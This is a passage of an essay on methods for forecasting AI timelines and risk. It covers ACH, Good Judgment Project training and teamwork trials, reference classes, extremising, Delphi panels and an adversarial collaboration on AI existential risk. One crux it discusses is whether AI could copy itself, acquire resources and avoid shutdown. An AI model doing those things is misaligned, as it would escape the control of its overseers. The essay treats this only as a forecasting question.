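Supporters of ACH can fairly object that most participants were beginners. Karvetski and Mandel's participants saw a single introductory slide, and the tutorial in the battleship experiment was part of a session of less than two hours. The British analysts, however, had taken the course their own organisation uses, so their trial tested ACH as agencies teach it. None of these trials tested people who had used ACH for years, who might do better.

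Critics also call the tasks artificial, because real analysts rarely receive exact percentages. This objection applies to the tribe problem, but the battleship, Iraq and graffiti cases used verbal and sometimes contradictory evidence, and ACH did not reliably help with those either. A more serious gap is that the researchers supplied the hypotheses, although Heuer's first step is to think of them. Someone who starts with one AI scenario may gain most from having to write down two others, and these trials provide almost no evidence about that benefit.

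Another defence of ACH is that participants didn't really use it. Most of the British analysts ignored its rule for adding up the ratings, and only about a third of the law students reported using the matrix. But Karvetski and Mandel took their participants through the ratings and the addition step by step, and they gained nothing. The addition rule is also the part of ACH that conflicts most with Bayes' rule, so following it more strictly is unlikely to improve accuracy.

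The annotator on Hypothesis suggests a more charitable reason for the rule. People often count evidence in favour of their theory without noticing that it fits the rival theories equally well. Step 4 already deals with this mistake by removing such evidence. Ignoring the remaining supporting evidence throws away information that distinguishes between the hypotheses.

The same reader suggests that Heuer's ideas may already have made analysts less biased, which would leave the trials little to improve. The matrices that unaided British analysts drew fit this suggestion, and they also mean that the trial partly compared ACH with something similar. But some professional analysts still have bias that training can reduce, as Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues found in an experiment that included most of the national risk analysts in one European country (*Debiasing training reduces confirmation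 bias in national risk analysts*).

Jennifer Stromer-Galley and colleagues have studied more flexible support for reasoning. Their technique drops the matrix and lets supporting evidence count when people rank the hypotheses, so Wilcox and Mandel did not treat it as a test of ACH. If analysts reason better with it, that supports helping people compare hypotheses, but not Heuer's method for doing so.

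Finally, a matrix leaves a record, which Heuer argued shows colleagues exactly where they disagree. That could be valuable in arguments about AI timelines, but none of these trials measured it. Dhami and colleagues found that ACH users' final conclusions matched their preceding judgements less often than unaided analysts' did, so the record may not show how the analyst reached the answer. In evaluations at the US Naval Postgraduate School of software that lets groups share a matrix, working together could reduce confirmation bias or make it worse, depending on which biases the members started with.

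Forecasters can keep the matrix without tallying its consistency ratings. They can replace each rating with an estimate of how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, add a row at the top for the starting probabilities, and combine the numbers using Bayes' rule. Colleagues can then see whether they disagree with the starting probabilities or with the estimates for a particular piece of evidence.

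## Trials of forecaster training, group methods and averaging

The largest randomised trials of forecasting methods took place between 2011 and 2015, in contests sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, used its volunteers to test training, teamwork and the selection of top performers.

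### Training, teamwork and selection

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years of the tournament. Volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They could revise their probabilities until each question closed, after 102 days on average.

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of two 45-minute training modules or to none. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join an online team of up to 25. In the second year, they put 60 forecasters from the top 2% of performers, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams.

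The table shows average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month. They use Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2, so always answering 50% to yes/no questions would score 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
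| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, trained people working alone scored 8% lower than untrained people working alone (lower is better). Untrained team members scored 18% lower, trained team members 28% lower and superforecasters 51% lower. The first week is a better guide to AI timelines because that was when the answer was furthest away. In that week, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams, though both did better than people working alone.

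Mellers and colleagues conclude that the results contradict the view that forecasters should work independently. But comparing individuals' scores, as they did, doesn't test the main argument for independence, which is that averaging forecasts cancels out separate errors. Team members also received extra training in teamwork, which may explain part of their advantage.

People who worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts did better than those who saw no other forecasts. Seeing others' forecasts can therefore help, at least when they come from a whole crowd and not from one prominent forecaster.

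The superforecasters' results are impressive but harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't keep a comparison group of equally good people in ordinary teams. If the superforecasters had simply been lucky in the first year, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that their scores held up for two years in a row. This suggests that much of the difference was skill, but nobody can tell how much of it came from working in elite teams. Superforecasters also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

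Revising often matters because forecasts become outdated. When volunteers forecast 100%, they were right only about 70% of the time early in the forecasting period and about 90% of the time near the end. Training improved calibration, but trained forecasters were still somewhat overconfident.

### What an hour of training taught

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of the training experiment. Each year, trained forecasters' Brier scores were between 6% and 12% lower than untrained forecasters'. In the second year, trained forecasters averaged 0.34 and untrained forecasters 0.39. The analysis includes only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so if training affected who persisted, the comparison was no longer fully randomized.

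One of the two first-year modules taught people to reason about probabilities by using comparison classes, averaging several estimates, consulting statistical models and avoiding common biases. The other taught them to think in scenarios by imagining more possible futures, questioning their assumptions and checking that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to no more than 100%.

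Scenario training was the closest these trials came to testing the advice to consider alternative hypotheses. It improved scores by 11% in Chang and colleagues' sample, compared with 10% for probability training. It also helped in the larger sample that Mellers and colleagues analysed, but less than probability training did. In Tetlock's earlier scenario exercises, by contrast, experts raised their probabilities without becoming more accurate. Scenario training may have done better because it included a lesson on making probabilities add up, but the researchers did not test that lesson separately.

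In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts explained with comparison classes had an average error score of 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all forecasts whose explanations named a principle. Forecasts explained with other political perspectives had a higher average error (0.63). Those with post-mortems had the highest of these scores (1.04), probably because people conduct post-mortems after a forecast has gone badly.

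These are correlations. People who use comparison classes may be better forecasters anyway, and they may use them mainly when a good one is available. A trial that taught only this habit to one group could show whether the habit itself improves accuracy.

### The outside view

Forecasting from comparison classes is also called taking the outside view. It has three steps:

1. Choose a reference class, a group of past cases similar to the one in question.
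2. Find the base rate, the share of those cases in which the event happened.
3. Adjust that rate for what is different about the present case.

In September 2011, the contest asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the rate at which such events had happened in four-month periods, and lowered the probability as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored a very poor 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. But events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so this result doesn't show that 20% was a bad starting point.

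Chang and colleagues apply the method to the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. About 4% of countries had nuclear weapons, 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and 17% of countries in the Middle East did. All three rates are far below the near-certainty that American leaders expressed. But Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and a reference class of countries with that history would probably have a much higher rate.

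The choice of class matters even more for AI. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance of HLMI within ten years. One reference class is the 70 years of AI research since 1956, none of which has produced it. Laplace's rule turns such a record into a probability. If every possible yearly chance was equally plausible at the start, then after *n* years without success, the chance of a first success in the next *m* years is:

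*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

With *n* = 70 and *m* = 10, this is 10 ÷ 81, or 12%. Another reference class is tests that researchers designed to be hard for AI. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. For illustration, say that AI mastered 80% of such tests within ten years.

The forecasters in the table then see evidence that is three times as likely if HLMI will arrive within ten years as if it will not, and they all apply Bayes' rule correctly.

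| Reference class | Base rate | After the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of AI research since 1956 | 12% | 30% |
| Years since 2012, when deep learning took off | 40% | 67% |
| Hard tests of AI | 80% | 92% |

The highest and lowest starting points differ by 68 percentage points, and the final forecasts differ by 62. This gives an anchoring index of about 0.9, even though nobody made a mistake in adjusting.

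Both main classes are defensible, though a critic can object that computers were too weak to produce HLMI for most of the years since 1956, or that passing a test is much easier than doing every human task. Forecasters who settle on a date before picking a class can find one that supports it, and the base rate will then look like independent evidence. They can guard against this by listing several classes before calculating any rates, then taking a weighted average of the rates. Equal weights on the 12% and the 80% would give a starting point of 46%.

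### Averaging and extremising

The Good Judgment Project also combined its volunteers' forecasts. According to Mellers and colleagues, its best algorithm weighted some forecasters more than others, discounted older forecasts and then extremised the result by pushing the combined probability away from 50%.

Suppose three people start from 50% and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their probability to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with all three pieces should be at about 93%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1.

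One common way to extremise is to raise the odds of the average to a power *a*:

extremised odds = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))ᵃ

Here *a* = 3 gives exactly the right answer. But if all three people read the same article, they share one piece of evidence, and the right answer is still 70%. Extremising to 93% would then raise the expected Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, from 0.21 to 0.26, which is worse than always answering 50%.

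Organisers therefore need to know how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which is another reason to collect private estimates and the reasoning behind them before any discussion. Organisers can also choose the value of *a* that would have worked best on past questions with known answers, but there is no such record for AGI forecasts.

Extremising can even push a forecast in the wrong direction when the base rate is far from 50%. Suppose the three people start from 10%, and each finds independent evidence that raises their probability to 20%. Someone with all the evidence should say 56%. The formula with *a* = 3 gives 1.5%, because it treats 20% as evidence against the event. Anyone extremising a forecast of an AI milestone has to decide what probability people started from, and the reference classes above give probabilities that differ by 68 percentage points.

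### Delphi panels and the four-step protocol

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts learn from one another without deferring to the most prominent member of the group. Panellists first answer privately. An organiser then sends them a summary of everyone's estimates and reasons, without names, and they answer again. After two or more rounds, the organiser usually reports the median.

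Anonymity stops panellists from giving a number extra weight because a famous forecaster chose it, and lets them change their minds without losing face. It works less well if they recognise whose argument they are reading. Many people in AI would guess the source of a forecast of 2027 that rests on AI speeding up its own development. Panellists can also anchor on the summary of the group's forecasts if they move towards the median just to fit in.

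In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. They were more accurate than simple averages of separate estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, also with two ties. But they did not consistently beat other structured group methods. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions.

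The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds open discussion. Participants research a question and privately give a lowest, highest and best estimate. They then see the group's estimates, discuss the evidence and privately estimate again, and the organiser averages the answers. Because participants don't have to agree, a confident speaker gains less by pressing the others to give in.

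In a 2018 study, Victoria Hemming and colleagues randomly divided 76 people into eight groups, which used IDEA to forecast events on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individuals, and second estimates were better than first ones. No group skipped the discussion, though, so some of the improvement may have come from more time to think and look things up.

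In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND used the Delphi method to ask a panel when a machine would be able to score above 150 on standard IQ tests. The median answer was before the end of the 20th century, but no machine could do it by then. One miss doesn't discredit the method, since nobody tested whether the same experts would have done better without it. In 2021 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues used Delphi to ask experts which questions about AI forecasting most needed research. One of the top priorities was how to validate forecasts before their final outcomes are known.

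Until then, reviewers can assess an AI Delphi study only by its procedure, such as who sat on the panel and whether answers were really anonymous. Convergence between rounds is not a sign of accuracy. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers learn more from structured disagreement than from consensus, because they need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. A Delphi report that gives only the final median omits that information.

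### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute followed up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

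For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the sceptics and concerned participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their views about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

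The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Not all of this small change came from persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It seems disappointing that even this answer would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average, but the martingale property limits how much any question can be expected to narrow a gap. In an invented example, both sides think there is a 20% chance that evaluators will find these abilities:

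| Finding by 2030 | Chance | Concerned person's risk estimate | Sceptic's risk estimate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous abilities | 20% | 41% | 3% | 38 points |
| No dangerous abilities | 80% | 21% | 0.5% | 20.5 points |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 1% | 24 points |

As long as the concerned person's estimate stays higher, a question can be expected to narrow the gap between two people's estimates only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. If they agree, the average gap afterwards equals the gap today, even if both learn a lot from the answer. People who make similar short-range forecasts will therefore find few questions that can be expected to narrow the gap, however reasonable they are.

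Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances (40% and 30%) that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years.

The two sides also took different outside views. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics as "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did after humans spread. In discussion, the two sides did not find a shared way to choose between these reference classes.

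One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. They might be deferring to their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would see a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence.

Participants in other adversarial collaborations seem to have changed their beliefs more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% gave more complicated answers. But scientists can often run an experiment on the point in dispute, which the AI participants could not do. The AI project also had no comparison group and no outcomes to score, so we can't tell from it whether the procedure made anyone more accurate.

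### From contests to AI timelines

Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, advise organisations to concentrate on judgements between the entirely predictable and the seemingly impossible. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores or AI company revenues probably belong there, but it is less clear that forecasts of when AGI will arrive do. In the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, the longest question stayed open for 418 days. Volunteers could learn from dozens of resolved questions a year, whereas someone forecasting AGI may wait decades for one result.

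Skill in these contests may not carry over to AI, even at short range. Superforecasters had proved themselves on other subjects but underestimated AI progress in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the training could make this worse, because the scenario module included a warning against predicting too much change. That advice is useful if most political crises lead to little change, but harmful if forecasters already expect too little from AI.

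Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, points out that working analysts face different conditions from contest forecasters. People in a prediction market choose their questions, decide when to update and get clear feedback. They are also volunteers, so they may like numerical forecasting and be good at it. Analysts usually answer questions their managers assign, to a deadline, and are more accountable for their answers.

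Mandel was responding to a study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, who found that a prediction market for US intelligence analysts was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. To score the reports, Stastny and Lehner asked five analysts who had already made their own forecasts to estimate the probabilities the reports implied.

| Forecast | Mean Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
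| Five analysts' own forecasts | 0.194 |
| Probabilities they inferred from the reports | 0.252 |
| Their own forecasts after reading the reports | 0.150 |

Working alone, the five were about as accurate as the market. They did better after reading the reports, though their lead over the market was not statistically significant. The reports may have contained useful information that the analysts found hard to turn into a probability on someone else's behalf. Mandel concludes that the study can't show whether markets beat traditional analysis, and recommends giving the same questions to a market and to analysts working in the usual way.

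His objection applies less to the Good Judgment Project's training experiment. Trained and untrained volunteers worked under the same conditions, so those conditions can't explain why the trained group did better. Training might still help less in a job with assigned questions and little feedback. AI timeline forecasters can state probabilities and revise them whenever they like, as contest forecasters do. But like people in that kind of job, they rarely find out whether they were right, and they usually have to defend their views in public.
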